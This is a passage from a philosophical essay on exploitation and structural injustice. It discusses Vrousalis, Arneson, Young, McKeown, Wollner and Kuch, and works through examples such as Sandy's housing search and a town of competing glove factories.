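The footnote is part of a distinction between structural and interpersonal domination. A prison can't continue unless its guards keep discipline, so a guard who does only this takes part in structural domination. A guard who beats prisoners more than the prison needs adds interpersonal domination. Vrousalis thinks that capitalism similarly needs owners who try to get as much work as possible from their employees, and that it keeps going partly because it leaves workers to choose between dominated work and no work. On this account, it is still people who dominate others, but they can do so just by doing what their position requires.

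### The surgeon and the free riders

Arneson thinks theories like this condemn innocent people, such as the man who sells sandwiches to the hungry at a fair price. Vrousalis discusses a more dramatic example of Arneson's, in which he lives in a remote region with only one surgeon. She finds that he has a cancer that will soon kill him. He would give everything he owns for an operation, but she charges a modest price, better than fair, and makes a good living from patients like him.

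Vrousalis had already replied to Arneson in *Exploitation as Domination: A response to Arneson* (2016), where he distinguished his view from Allen Wood's, on which using a person's vulnerability is enough for exploitation. In the 2019 paper, he says that the surgeon uses the patient's vulnerability but doesn't clearly make him her servant, and that we would need to know more about their circumstances to tell.

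This is unsatisfying, because his definition seems to give a clear answer. The patient has a good reason to want the operation, whatever power the surgeon has. But he pays her because she can refuse to operate, just as people pay for sandwiches because the seller can refuse to hand them over. If that is domination, most sellers dominate their customers. Vrousalis could instead appeal to his condition about labour and say that at a fair price the surgeon gives about as much work as she gets. But then the main difference between her and the man at the pit is how much each asks for, which is roughly Arneson's view.

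Arneson's other examples are meant to show that people can exploit others without having power over them. In one, some farmers take turns guarding their village at night, while others enjoy the protection but refuse to help. Arneson says the others exploit the guards, but Vrousalis thinks they are merely unfair. He changes the story so that the guards live at the edge of the village, where bandits would do the most harm. The others now have power over the guards, because it would be too dangerous for the guards to stop, and they exploit the guards if they use that power in a dominating way. Vrousalis adds the case of a woman fleeing persecution who hides in a man's boat while he rows across a river. She takes advantage of his effort, perhaps unfairly, but it would be strange to say she exploits him.

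Vrousalis objects more broadly that if exploitation is just unfair treatment, the word adds nothing. He also thinks Arneson is too easy on people like Ant. In Arneson's version of the fable, Ant sells provisions at a very high price, which raises her welfare from 3 to 12 and Grasshopper's from 2 to 3. Arneson sees nothing wrong with this because Ant still has less than she deserves, compared with Grasshopper, but Vrousalis thinks she is preying on the weak.

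Vrousalis and Arneson's disagreement about Ant is moral, but their disagreement about the farmers is partly about what "exploitation" means. Vrousalis offers to call his concept "shmexploitation" if Arneson wants to keep the usual term for unfairness. People who think the idle farmers treat the guards badly, but not by making them servants, can agree with both philosophers.

### The book and its critics

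In *Exploitation as Domination* (2022), Vrousalis argues that capital is simply a monetary title to control over other people's capacity to work, so capitalism is unjust by its nature. *Exploitation and Domination in Application* (Barn 2023) sets out the principle behind this, the Non-Servitude Proviso. When people have to cooperate under a division of labour, none of them should have one-sided control over anyone else's capacity to work, unless there is a special justification. One person has such control if he can decide what work another does, how hard or for how long, and she has no such control over him.

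Control depends on what someone can decide, so the principle seems to rely less on states of mind than the 2019 account did. A factory owner who leaves everything to a manager may have the final say over a thousand people's work without ever having thought about it.

Barn finds the theory convincing about wage labour but not about surrogacy. Vrousalis holds that people who pay a surrogate mother control her reproductive capacity and exploit her. But Barn points out that the surrogate has something the infertile couple need and can't provide for themselves, just as egg owners would if people lived on omelettes. By the same reasoning, then, the surrogate dominates the couple. The couple could go to another surrogate, but they would still depend on fertile women as a class, much as workers depend on employers. Barn thinks a theory is mistaken if it implies that poor surrogates are the dominators.

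Vrousalis could reply, as the 2019 paper says, that in a capitalist society wealth normally goes with power over others. A surrogate who takes the job because she is poor has little real control over anything. This reply is reasonable, but it means that we can't tell who dominates whom from a single transaction, even one with only two parties.

Barn also argues that domination harms the people who dominate, for example when norms of masculinity prevent men from forming close relationships. She adds that if carrying a child for someone else is exploitative because it is unpaid effort under other people's control, ordinary pregnancy may be too.

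Cicerchia (2023), in a review of *Exploitation as Domination*, welcomes Vrousalis's view that workers in rich countries may benefit from cheap labour abroad but don't exploit the people who do it, because they don't control that labour. Under theories that compare people's shares of work and income, by contrast, a well-paid worker in a rich country could be an exploiter. Cicerchia criticises Vrousalis for giving no theory of class conflict to explain how exploited people could end their exploitation. Vrousalis favours a democratic socialism that combines public control of investment with limited markets.

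D'Amato (2025) holds in *What is the relationship between domination and exploitation?* that Vrousalis should be an anarchist. The essay opens with a passage from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who sees the exploitation of labour as a sign that a society has already split into rulers and ruled. If Clastres is right, getting rid of private employers would not be enough.

Vrousalis had allowed for something like this at the end of his 2013 article. He wrote that technical experts could exploit people who lack their knowledge. He also left open whether the rule of capitalists over workers might be only one form of a deeper domination of human beings by capital, which could conceivably outlast the capitalists. Workers might then be dominated without any person dominating them. It is hard to see how that could be exploitation on any of his definitions, since all of them require someone who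 gains.

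## Young: exploitation as a form of oppression between social groups

Vrousalis thinks exploitation requires an exploiter who has power over someone and is disposed to use it. The political theorist Iris Marion Young does not require this. She thinks one social group can exploit another even if nobody in the first group sets out to dominate anyone, because ordinary rules and habits keep passing the benefits of the second group's work to the first.

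In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter reprinted from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Young (2014) treats exploitation as one kind of oppression. "Oppression" traditionally means tyranny, and most Americans would have used it to describe South Africa under apartheid. From the 1960s, left-wing movements in the United States also used it for disadvantages that people suffer in societies without a tyrant. Officials apply the usual rules and employers hire people they feel comfortable with, and together these actions hold some groups back, though most of the people who contribute are just doing their jobs.

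Young concludes that an oppressed group need not have a corresponding group of oppressors. She accepts that people also harm members of oppressed groups on purpose, through acts such as rape, beatings and lockouts. She also holds that for every oppressed group there is a privileged group that benefits, and so has an interest in things staying as they are, even if its members have done nothing that looks like oppressing.

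She doesn't think one definition can cover everything that movements have called oppression, and she says that attempts to find one have led to fruitless arguments about whose oppression is worse. She lists five conditions instead, any of which is enough to make a group oppressed:

- Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another.
- Marginalised people are those whom the labour system cannot or will not use, such as many old, disabled or long-term unemployed people.
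- Powerless people take orders but rarely give them, and their work gives them little chance to develop skills or use their own judgement.
- Under cultural imperialism, a dominant group treats its own experience and culture as normal and everyone else's as deviant.
- Violence is oppressive when people have to live in fear of attack because of the group they belong to.

For Young, a social group is one that people usually find themselves already in, as women or as Navajo, and that shapes how they see themselves and how others treat them. It differs from a set of people who share an attribute, such as brown eyes, and from an association that people set up and join. Social groups don't hold meetings or make decisions. Ferguson objected that only organisations that can make decisions are open to blame, but this doesn't count against Young's claim, because she isn't blaming men or white people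 as groups.

### From class to gender and race

Young starts with Marx's question of how there can still be a ruling class when the law lets everyone choose their employer. She follows the political theorist C. B. Macpherson rather than relying on Marx's calculation of surplus labour. Macpherson thought capitalism is unjust because some people use their abilities under other people's control and for other people's benefit. Workers lose more from this than owners gain. A man who packs boxes for ten hours a day gives his employer ten hours of work, but he also loses the energy he might have spent learning an instrument or running a club, and the employer doesn't get that.

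Young objects to definitions like Roemer's because they are based on who ends up with what, not on the process that produces it. If a government shared out wealth but left institutions alone, she argues, the same process would make people unequal again. This is a little unfair to Roemer, since sharing out the seed in his corn economy would change who has to work for whom. Her objection applies better to households, where a husband and wife could have equal savings and each own half the house, and she might still do most of the housework.

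Young thinks women transfer the results of their material work to men, along with care and sexual attention. She says that in most of the world's farming systems, men take to market what women have produced and often keep all the income. She cites the French sociologist Christine Delphy, who describes marriage as a class relation. According to Delphy, a wife is exploited because she works for someone she depends on, whatever tasks she does. The philosopher Ann Ferguson adds that women give men and children emotional support and get relatively little back from men. Paid work can follow the same pattern. Waitresses, nurses and clerical workers spend much of their day calming, pleasing or looking after people, and this work is often unnoticed and underpaid.

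Suppose a couple both have 40-hour jobs, and she does 25 hours a week of housework and childcare while he does 10. With an equal split each would do 17.5 hours, so he gains 7.5 hours a week, or 390 a year, which is nearly ten working weeks. He may never have thought about it, and she may never have complained. Whether he exploits her on Ferguson's definition depends on whether he ought to have noticed. Young's account doesn't require an answer to that, because it concerns a pattern across millions of households.

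The pattern can also benefit men who do their share. A man who does half the housework in his home may win a promotion over a woman who does most of it in hers and can't stay late. He has no household dealings with her, and he hasn't taken advantage of her in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case on a larger scale. Many American women became schoolteachers because law and medicine were closed to them, so the country got unusually well-qualified teachers. The entry says this discrimination may have been exploitative, even if unintentionally.

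Young suggests menial labour as a category of racial exploitation. The word "menial" originally referred to the work of servants, and she argues that wherever there is racism, people assume that members of the oppressed group should serve the privileged one. Few Americans now keep servants, but guests at good hotels are still served by porters and chambermaids, who are often Black or Latino. On a building site, labourers fetch and carry for the welders and electricians, who get the credit.

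Young calls this category provisional, and she leaves open whether white people as a group gain from the lower wages of Black and Latino workers or only their employers do. This matters to her theory because, if only employers gain, those low wages are class exploitation made worse by racism, not a transfer from one racial group to another. Menial service fits her definition better, since hotel guests and diners also benefit from it. She draws mainly on the social theory of the 1970s and 1980s and doesn't measure any of these transfers.

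### Sandy looks for a flat

Young (2003), in the lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, uses the story of Sandy to explain how a social structure can harm someone without anyone intending it. She uses the same example in *Responsibility for Justice*, a book published after her death. Sandy is a single mother with two children. A developer has bought her building and plans to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, so she looks for somewhere to live closer to work.

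The few flats near the mall are very expensive. The cheaper suburban ones are on the far side of the city, so she will need a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months, she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. She would sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit. She has spent her savings on the down payment for the car, so she can't take the flat and may become homeless.

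The agent who helped her went out of his way to arrange viewings. The deposit is normal practice, and so is selling a building to a developer. Young considers blaming the landlord who sold it, but replies that under current laws and customs, landlords aren't expected to find their tenants somewhere else to live.

Sandy's story illustrates each part of Young's idea of structure. Sandy's social position, as a tenant with a low wage, gives her fewer options than a landlord or the head of a zoning board has. Everyone follows rules and routines, such as asking for a deposit. Past decisions have become physical facts, such as the roads and railways that planners laid out long ago. People's choices also combine into results that nobody chose. For example, many people move to the suburbs because they think the suburbs are safer and more comfortable than the city. Shops and good schools follow them,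 while some city neighbourhoods lose money and get worse. Sandy prefers the suburbs too, so she helps in a small way to keep up the rents she can't afford.

Young calls Sandy's situation an injustice rather than a misfortune for two reasons. Sandy works steadily and looks after her children, so her situation isn't her fault. It also isn't bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because a city that leaves housing mostly to the market will predictably have too few decent cheap homes.

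In a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024), Jonathan Wolff distinguishes structural harm, which may just be an unfortunate result of social processes, from structural injustice, which requires some further reason to think the harm is unjust. In Sandy's case, the best reason is probably that the city could prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. If every policy that housed Sandy made another family homeless, it would be harder to say that anyone had treated her unjustly.

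More people may wrong Sandy than Young suggests. As Estlund (2020) points out, a structural injustice might still rest on wrongful conduct by individuals, even if none of them has hostile motives. Suppose there are so few flats near the mall because homeowners keep going to planning meetings to block new ones. They have never heard of Sandy, but we could still say that they shouldn't do it. Young also mentions that Sandy's old building was falling apart, and elsewhere in the lecture she says that landlords who fail to maintain their buildings deserve blame and punishment. So by Young's own standards someone has probably wronged Sandy, though this isn't what leaves her without a home.

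### Is anyone exploiting her?

Sandy's homelessness doesn't seem to be exploitation, because nobody needs her to be homeless in order to gain. The developer profits from the empty building, and would profit just as much if she had found a flat the next day. The new landlord, who asks for a deposit she can't pay, lets the flat to somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about unemployed people, who may be oppressed but aren't exploited unless others gain from their lack of work. If their presence lets employers pay lower wages, the employers exploit the workers they employ, not the unemployed.

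The housing shortage works in a similar way. Suppose 100 families are looking for 90 flats, and competition raises the rent by $300 a month before the last 10 give up. The 90 who find flats pay their landlords an extra $27,000 a month in total. The other 10 pay nothing and are the worst off, but if the shortage allows exploitation, its victims are the tenants. Thomas Hodgskin, a nineteenth-century critic of capitalism, thought that landlords exploit tenants just as capitalists exploit workers, since both live off other people's labour because of a legal title. Rent comes out of wages, so on a broad reading it also fits Young's idea of a transfer of the results of labour.

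Sandy thought her old rent was too high, and she is a wage worker, a group Young thinks is exploited as a class. But losing her home is closer to marginalisation, since the housing market excludes tenants who can't pay. Structural injustice is therefore a broader idea than structural exploitation, and Sandy's story is better evidence that people can be harmed without a culprit than that they can be exploited without one.

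### Responsibility without blame

We usually assign responsibility by looking for someone who caused a harm, knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise, and then punishing them or making them pay. Young calls this the liability model. She includes strict liability, under which people have to pay for harm they caused even if they weren't at fault. The model assumes a normal state of affairs, which the wrongdoer disturbs and a court tries to restore. Under this model, finding one suspect guilty also usually clears the others.

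Neither feature fits Sandy's case, since the normal state of affairs harms her and nobody can trace her eviction to one couple's wish to live downtown. For such cases Young proposes political responsibility, which she later called the social connection model. On this model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to join others in changing it. This responsibility concerns future action, and people have a lot of choice about how to meet it.

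Young considers the objection that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that people can decide where to act by considering their connection to an injustice, their power over it, the privileges they get from it and their interest in changing it. The head of the zoning board has power. A couple who bought one of the new condominiums have little power but are comfortable enough to support a campaign for cheaper housing. Sandy has the strongest interest, and Young thinks victims share the responsibility and often understand the problem best. McKeown doubts that someone in Sandy's position would have time for activism.

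Young also has a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused make excuses or look for someone else to accuse, but a city can't fix its housing market unless they cooperate. She still wants to blame banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods, and she says that the liability model is indispensable for such wrongs.

Critics think this is too kind to people who profit from an injustice and could do something about it. In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who ignore a responsibility eventually deserve blame. Suppose the couple in the condominium learn how the housing market works and do nothing for twenty years. If they are still responsible only for the future, they can never have failed in their responsibility. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that Young's model plays down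 the guilt of Americans, as a political body, for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends the model but describes the difficulty as a dilemma, because blame doesn't suit harms without an identifiable perpetrator, yet letting everyone off is morally intolerable.

We can accept Nussbaum's objection without giving up much of Young's theory. We can blame people for ignoring the shortage once they knew about it and could have helped, without blaming anyone for the shortage itself. This is close to Ferguson's negligence clause, applied to a process instead of a deal.

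Young gives beneficiaries a special responsibility, but only because they can adapt to change without serious hardship, not because they have gained. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in an unjust process doesn't itself make people responsible, and that benefiting from the injustice is one of the things that might. This seems right for exploitation at least. If a husband has gained 390 hours a year from his wife's extra work, that gain is surely a reason for him to do more now, in addition to his being able to cope with it.

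### Structures that powerful people could change

McKeown thinks Young goes wrong earlier, in saying that structures exist only in what people do. In her chapter of the 2024 book, she argues that a structure exists before people act and gives them interests and powers. Sandy's landlord could evict her because the law protects his ownership, and he had an interest in selling because the building was worth more without her. Sandy would gain from stronger rights for tenants, but for now she needs landlords to like her, which gives her a reason not to campaign for those rights. On this view, we can ask who has the power to change a structure and why they don't use it.

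McKeown therefore distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. In pure structural injustice, nobody intended or could have foreseen the result, and nobody can put it right. Avoidable injustice is foreseeable, and powerful people or organisations could remedy it but fail to. Deliberate injustice continues because powerful agents keep it going for their own benefit. She classes homelessness as avoidable and sweatshop conditions as deliberate.

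These kinds of structural injustice correspond roughly to the states of mind that philosophers distinguish in individual exploiters. People caught up in a pure injustice are much like the innocent Red at Steiner's auction, while an avoidable injustice resembles negligence. A structural injustice can change from one kind to another. Suppose a city's housing shortage starts by accident. If the council reads a report on how to end the shortage and does not act on it, the shortage becomes avoidable. It becomes deliberate if council members who own flats vote against new building to keep rents up.

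Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, suggests that an injustice may count as structural precisely because we can't trace it to anyone. She would say that the last case has turned from a structural injustice into an ordinary one with culprits. McKeown's usage has the advantage of keeping the tenants' complaint the same throughout, since their rents are just as high and they can't move for the same reasons. But calling an injustice structural then doesn't tell us whether anyone intends the harm.

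### Is the transfer wrong in itself?

McKeown (2016), in *Global Structural Exploitation*, had already revised Young's definition of exploitation. Young often says that women or workers transfer their "energies", which McKeown finds too vague because it is unclear what energies are or how to measure them. She defines structural exploitation as the forced transfer of "productive powers" from groups that society ranks lower, to the benefit of groups that it ranks higher. Productive powers include a person's ability to work and her ability to develop as a person, as in Macpherson's example of lost energy.

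McKeown's main example is migrant domestic work. The International Labour Organization counted 52.6 million domestic workers in 2010, 19 million more than in the mid-1990s. On Marx's strict definition, a maid produces surplus value if she works for an agency, which profits from her, but not if a family hires her directly, even if she cleans the same kind of house for the same pay. McKeown's definition covers both cases. It also refers to social rank, which she thinks helps to explain who ends up in these jobs. In 1940, 59.5% of Black women in the American labour force were domestic workers, and a theory that mentions only owners and workers can't explain why. She admits that, unlike Marx's, her definition can't produce a measurable rate of exploitation, so on this point she improves on Young only by being more specific.

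People can be "forced" in this sense without anyone threatening them. McKeown takes the idea from the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who says that people without property are forced to work for owners, "though not necessarily forced by those people". A man may freely choose the local factory from the jobs he can get, but if he needs to eat and can't afford to move away, his whole range of choices has been forced on him.

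Working people pay taxes that support children and the sick. This steadily transfers the results of one group's labour to another, and the state will use force against those who refuse to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this case as an objection to Marx, because the transfer doesn't seem to be wrongful exploitation. McKeown's definition excludes it because children and the sick aren't a socially superior group. Young's fuller account also excludes it, because she says that exploitation maintains the power, status and wealth of people who already have more.

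A transfer to people who have more isn't always wrong either. Robert Nozick imagined a million basketball fans who each pay an extra 25 cents of their earnings to watch Wilt Chamberlain, which makes him $250,000 richer and much wealthier than they are. Some people object to the resulting inequality, but it would be strange to say that he exploits his fans, because they could have stayed at home.

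This suggests that the transfer is wrong only if something unfairly limits the choices of the people who make it. But nearly everyone's choices are limited. Even a surgeon has to earn a living, and laws about property and training restrict what she can do. McKeown can't say that every limit set by social rules is force in the relevant sense, or almost every job would involve a forced transfer. She has to say which limits are unjust, and a definition of exploitation can't settle that.

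Household cases are harder to judge. Suppose a woman earns a good salary and could easily leave her husband, but does most of the housework because she feels she ought to. Young would point out that girls learn, more than boys do, to notice and smooth over other people's feelings. If this training counts as an unjust limit, the transfer of her labor to him can be wrong even though she has plenty of alternatives. If it doesn't, her housework is a gift to him, and her case is like that of Ferguson's photographer, who takes badly paid work because she enjoys it. It would help to know whether she would still want the arrangement after thinking about where the feeling came from, but she may not be sure herself.

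Even if the wrong begins with unjust limits, the transfer adds to it. Suppose that two towns bar a minority from skilled work. In one, the minority live on a small allowance and do no work for anyone else. In the other, they have slightly more money because they clean the majority's houses. The minority in the first town may well be worse off, and Young calls marginalisation perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression. But in the second town, the majority benefit from the minority's work, and they would have to clean their own houses if the rule ended.

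## When competition pushes people into exploiting others

Competition can limit employers' choices as well as workers'. A factory owner may think the wages she pays are unfair but keep paying them because she would go out of business if she paid more than her competitors. The philosopher Gabriel Wollner thinks a structure can be exploitative by putting people in positions where doing as well as they can for themselves requires taking unfair advantage of someone else.

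### Exploiters who are not individuals

Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*, rejects the usual picture of exploitation as something one individual does to another in a particular deal. He thinks it can be anonymous in three ways:

- It is non-individual when the exploiter, the exploited or both are group agents. A mining company that pushes a small country's government into a bad contract would be an example.
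- It is non-agential when the exploiter, the exploited or both are groups that can't decide anything, such as all the people who buy cheap clothes or all those who sew them.
- It is structural when a structure itself exploits.

In *Exploitation and the social economy*, Ferguson and Vrousalis (2019) remark that Wollner's conclusions get more radical as he goes on. Few people would deny that a company can exploit someone, but many would deny that a structure can. They report that Wollner uses the word "exploitation" so broadly because doing so helps us assign responsibility and find remedies, and because it fits what people protest against when they protest against exploitation. But protesters might be right that a structure should change and still be wrong that the structure exploits anyone.

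According to Cassee (2021), Wollner and Mathias Risse define exploitation as unfairness through power in their work on international trade. On their definition, someone is exploited if a powerful agent, a group of agents or a structure imposes the terms on which she cooperates with others, and the resulting division of benefits is unfair to her.

### Five glove factories

To see how competition could impose unfair terms, imagine a town where five firms make identical work gloves. Each employs 50 sewers, who work 2,000 hours a year and make 5 pairs an hour, so each firm makes 500,000 pairs a year. Cloth, rent and machines cost $3 a pair. The sewers earn $12 an hour, or $2.40 a pair, which we will assume for now is fair. The gloves sell for $5.60, which leaves each owner 20 cents a pair, or $100,000 a year.

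One owner notices that his sewers could earn only about $9 an hour anywhere else, and he cuts their pay to $9. His profit rises to 80 cents a pair, or $400,000 a year. He then lowers his price to $5.30 to win customers from the other firms. The other firms can't match that price while they pay $12 an hour, because each pair costs them $5.40. They cut pay too, and the price keeps falling until it reaches $5 and every owner again makes 20 cents a pair.

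Another owner, who hated cutting her sewers' pay, now raises it back to $12. If she keeps selling at $5, she loses $200,000 a year. If she charges $5.60, the wholesalers buy the same gloves from her rivals for less. She closes within a year. The other four firms hire more sewers at $9 to fill her orders, so at best her former workers earn what they did before the raise.

She paid $9 so that she could sell gloves at $5 and stay in business. In that sense she intended the low wage, unlike Ferguson's businessman with the regional shop, who only foresaw his low wages. But she would have paid $12 if her rivals had. She also believed that she was wronging her sewers, which makes her an exploiter by Ferguson's 2020 definition if her gain was unfair. And the wage depended on the sewers' weakness, since all five firms would have had to pay $12 if the sewers could have earned that elsewhere.

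She did have some choice. She could have paid $9.50 an hour by giving up half her profit, or $10 by giving up all of it. Arneson thinks markets leave people room to soften their terms in this way. In this case he is right about the first 50 cents or so of a raise, but not about the full $3. She could also have looked for customers willing to pay extra for fairly made gloves, or campaigned for a minimum wage of $12.

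### Kuch on competition

In *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, Kuch (2020) argues that markets allow, encourage and pressure people to exploit others. All three happen in the glove town. The owners could cut pay because the sewers had nothing better to go to, the first owner to do it quadrupled his profit, and the others would have lost money if they hadn't followed. Firms can also take advantage of what customers don't know, for example by selling a cheap printer that needs expensive ink, or save money by dumping toxic waste on people who have no dealings with them.

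Kuch contrasts this with bribery among doctors. If one doctor takes bribes, other doctors are under no pressure to do the same, but a firm that exploits people gains an advantage that its rivals must either match or compete without. The rivals usually can't stop competing. An owner may have put her savings into machines, and she and her staff live on what the firm earns. So even an owner who only wants to cover her costs may often have to aim for as much profit as she can make to be safe.

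For Kuch, exploitation is structural if people exploit others significantly and often, if we can trace this to an institution's rules and mechanisms, and if the people involved had moral standards when they entered the institution. The last condition rules out the explanation that markets are full of greedy people. Unlike on Roemer's account, sharing out property equally wouldn't solve the problem, because firms would still compete and could still exploit customers, suppliers and strangers.

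Kuch also thinks competition gradually changes what people find acceptable. Rousseau observed that whenever a ship is lost at sea, some merchant is glad to hear of it. From being pleased by their rivals' misfortunes, people move on to causing them, as a supermarket does when it legally puts local shops out of business. After that, running a misleading advertisement seems a small step, and then so does using a loophole in the law. Finally, a meat seller sees a rival charging surprisingly low prices. The rival may just be more efficient, but the meat seller can't find out, so he assumes the rival is mixing in rotten meat and starts to do the same.

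Each of these steps is believable, but Kuch calls the argument stylised and doesn't measure how far firms actually go. Many butchers compete on price for decades without selling rotten meat, so something must usually stop them. Kuch considers several possibilities:

- **Reputation.** Firms that treat people badly may lose customers, but only if the customers find out. Nobody can tell from a glove what the sewer earned.
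- **Regulation.** Kuch replies that the law can't easily ban misleading advertisements that contain no lies, and that people find loopholes or simply break the rules. This is less convincing about pay, since an hourly wage is fairly easy to define and check. A minimum wage of $12 would stop the glove firms from undercutting each other on pay, though not a firm abroad.
- **Sportsmanship.** The philosopher Joseph Heath compares business to games. Poker players may bluff but not mark the cards, and they usually respect the difference. Kuch answers that people can refuse to play poker but have to earn a living, and that doping is common in sport when a lot is at stake. Business also has more grey areas than football, where everyone knows that a player may kick the ball between an opponent's legs but not pick it up.
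- **Ordinary honesty.** People bring standards to work that they learned from their families and schools. Kuch thinks this can backfire, because someone who expected honesty feels betrayed when a competitor cheats, and may then cheat more readily than someone who expected nothing.

He accepts that all of these have some effect, and calls the result a tug-of-war. He adds that a firm may refrain from exploiting people only because it hasn't yet found a safe way to do it, which he calls latent exploitation. This is a fault, but the firm hasn't yet gained from exploiting anyone, so on the usual view that exploiters must gain, it is a readiness to exploit rather than a kind of exploitation.

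### Who gets the $3 an hour?

Many economists think competition cures exploitation, because if a firm makes extra profit by treating people unfairly, other firms will offer better terms until that profit disappears. Kuch replies that high start-up costs often keep new firms out, and that new products keep creating opportunities for exploitation. In the glove town, competition does remove the extra profit, but the sewers are no better off. The firms compete for customers, so the customers get the money. The sewers would get it only if the firms were short of sewers and had to bid for them.

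The wage cut costs each sewer $6,000 a year, or $1.5 million for all 250. If customers still buy 2.5 million pairs a year, they save 60 cents on each, which is also $1.5 million. Someone who buys two pairs a year saves $1.20. The owners each make $100,000 a year, the same as when pay was fair, although the first to cut pay made more for a while.

Whether an owner gains therefore depends on the comparison. She gains nothing compared with a town where everyone pays $12, but she gains her whole livelihood compared with paying $12 alone. The second comparison seems the right one for judging her conduct, since it describes the choice she has, and it fits Vrousalis's 2013 requirement of a net benefit. But it doesn't show where the sewers' $6,000 went. In standard cases of exploitation, the person who uses the victim's weakness also gets the gain, whereas here the owner uses the weakness and the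 customers get most of the money.

The customers aren't obvious exploiters. They never deal with the sewers, and most know nothing about them. A customer who insisted on paying $5.60 would only give the shop an extra 60 cents. Some customers are probably underpaid too. Wollner's second category would still let us call the customers a group that exploits without being able to act. One of his reasons for using the word "exploits" seems sound here: if the wage goes back up, the customers will have to pay for it, and we can tell them they have been getting their gloves too cheaply.

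Another possibility is that nobody exploits the sewers, because $9 is a fair wage. In *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, Richard (2021) explains Alan Wertheimer's reason for thinking so with the example of a motorist stranded in a snowstorm, who would pay up to 100 denarii for a rescue. A lone rescuer can charge him 100, but if another arrives and each would do it for 50, the price falls to 50 and neither can take unfair advantage of him. Matt Zwolinski and Benjamin Powell defend sweatshops on similar grounds, and add that these firms don't make unusually high profits. Jason Brennan argues that it isn't exploitative to pay a man $1 an hour if his work is worth only that much to anyone.

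The glove town example shows a weakness in Brennan's argument. A sewer makes five pairs of gloves an hour. After other costs, that hour's work brings in $13 when gloves sell for $5.60 a pair, but $10 when they sell for $5. Her work is now worth less because the price fell, and the price fell because the firms cut pay. So the lower value of her work can't justify the pay cut.

Richard criticises Wertheimer for a different reason. Competition largely stops once a firm has hired someone, because firms exist partly to avoid the cost of negotiating every task in a market. So there may be a wage that is fairer even by Wertheimer's standard, which more competition could bring about but nobody offers because reaching it would cost too much. Richard concludes that efficiency doesn't settle whether workers are exploited. If he is right, competition doesn't make $9 fair, but we still need a separate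 reason to think it unfair, such as that the sewers can't live decently on it.

Suppose the 50 sewers in one factory buy out the owner and share the profit. Kuch suggests worker-owned firms as a possible remedy, along with a basic income and rules that limit competition. But here ownership raises the sewers' pay only to $10 an hour, which restores $1 of the missing $3. They no longer have an employer who could be exploiting them. On Risse and Wollner's definition they are still exploited, because competition imposes a price on them that leaves them with too little. Someone who thinks exploitation needs an exploiter would say they are just badly paid.

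### Does pressure excuse the employer?

In a footnote to his 2013 article, Vrousalis says that a person can, without contradiction, be forced to exploit someone else. He disagrees with Goodin, who holds that people can be exploited only by someone who is free to decide whether to give them what they need. On Vrousalis's view, the glove-maker could be an exploiter even if she had no acceptable alternative.

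Vrousalis (2020), in *The Capitalist Cage*, argues that people who say structures dominate are confusing what makes domination possible with whoever does the dominating. In his example, someone pushes women, and only women, into pits, and a man then demands an extortionate price to pull one out. The man dominates the woman, and whoever pushes women into pits is what he calls a regulator, a third party that keeps the domination in place. Under capitalism the main regulator is the state, which enforces property rights, but market norms and capitalists themselves can also be regulators. Regulators limit what dominators can do, but people who act within those limits still dominate others, as the prison guards do in his 2019 paper.

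He adds that dominators don't need a common plan. In his example, a prison has 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Prisoners can become guards by squeezing through a few loopholes, and about 1% of the people there are always guards, without anyone having designed it that way. Each guard keeps discipline because it suits him. The owners of the glove firms could keep wages down in the same way without ever meeting. But the comparison fits their ownership of the factories better than the wage, because the guards as a group would lose if the prison closed, whereas the owners as a group make no more at a wage of $9 than they did at $12.

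Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, thinks that competitive pressure makes the employer's power worse. The market forces capitalists to maximise profits, which often means using their power against their workers' interests, so he concludes that they dominate their workers. A kind owner can't promise to put her sewers first if doing so would close the factory. This gives the sewers a good reason to object to her power over them, but not a reason to blame her.

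A critic could say that competitive pressure excuses the owner without making the market an exploiter. When a bank clerk opens the safe at gunpoint, we excuse the clerk and blame the robber. But nobody in the glove town threatened the owner. Her rivals only sold cheaper gloves, and most of them could say the same about their own rivals. So even if she isn't to blame, we can't assume that something else is.

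This seems right, but it doesn't show that nobody exploited the workers. We excuse people for things they have done, so if the owner has an excuse for exploiting her workers, she did exploit them. The market can still be exploitative in the way a road can be dangerous. If cars keep crashing on the same bend, it makes sense to rebuild the bend, even if some of the drivers were careless. This is nearly enough for Kuch, who mainly claims that markets lead people to exploit each other. Wollner needs more, because he holds that structures themselves can exploit, and the worker-owned factory supports his view better than the owner's case does.

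Kuch doesn't want to excuse exploiters either. He says we may have good reasons to think that a supplier who must exploit or go out of business should accept the loss. That is hard to apply to the glove-maker, since her closing left her sewers no better off. It is more reasonable to expect her to pay the extra 50 cents or so that she can afford, and to support a $12 minimum wage for the whole town. Zwolinski would object that higher wages eliminate jobs. If customers bought 8% fewer gloves at $5.60, for example, 20 of the 250 sewers would lose their jobs. But the minimum wage would cost her only about $8,000 a year in profit. If she campaigned against it to protect that profit, she could no longer say that she paid $9 only because her rivals did.

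## Is structural exploitation really exploitation, or only unjust background conditions?

A sceptic could accept everything in the story of the glove town except the word "structural". The sewers have poor options, which may be unjust, and some employers may take unfair advantage of that. On this view, these two points are enough to describe the case, and adding that the market also exploits people is confusing. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski goes further and thinks we can usually learn little from unjust background conditions about whether an employer is exploiting anyone.

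### Zwolinski's two cases

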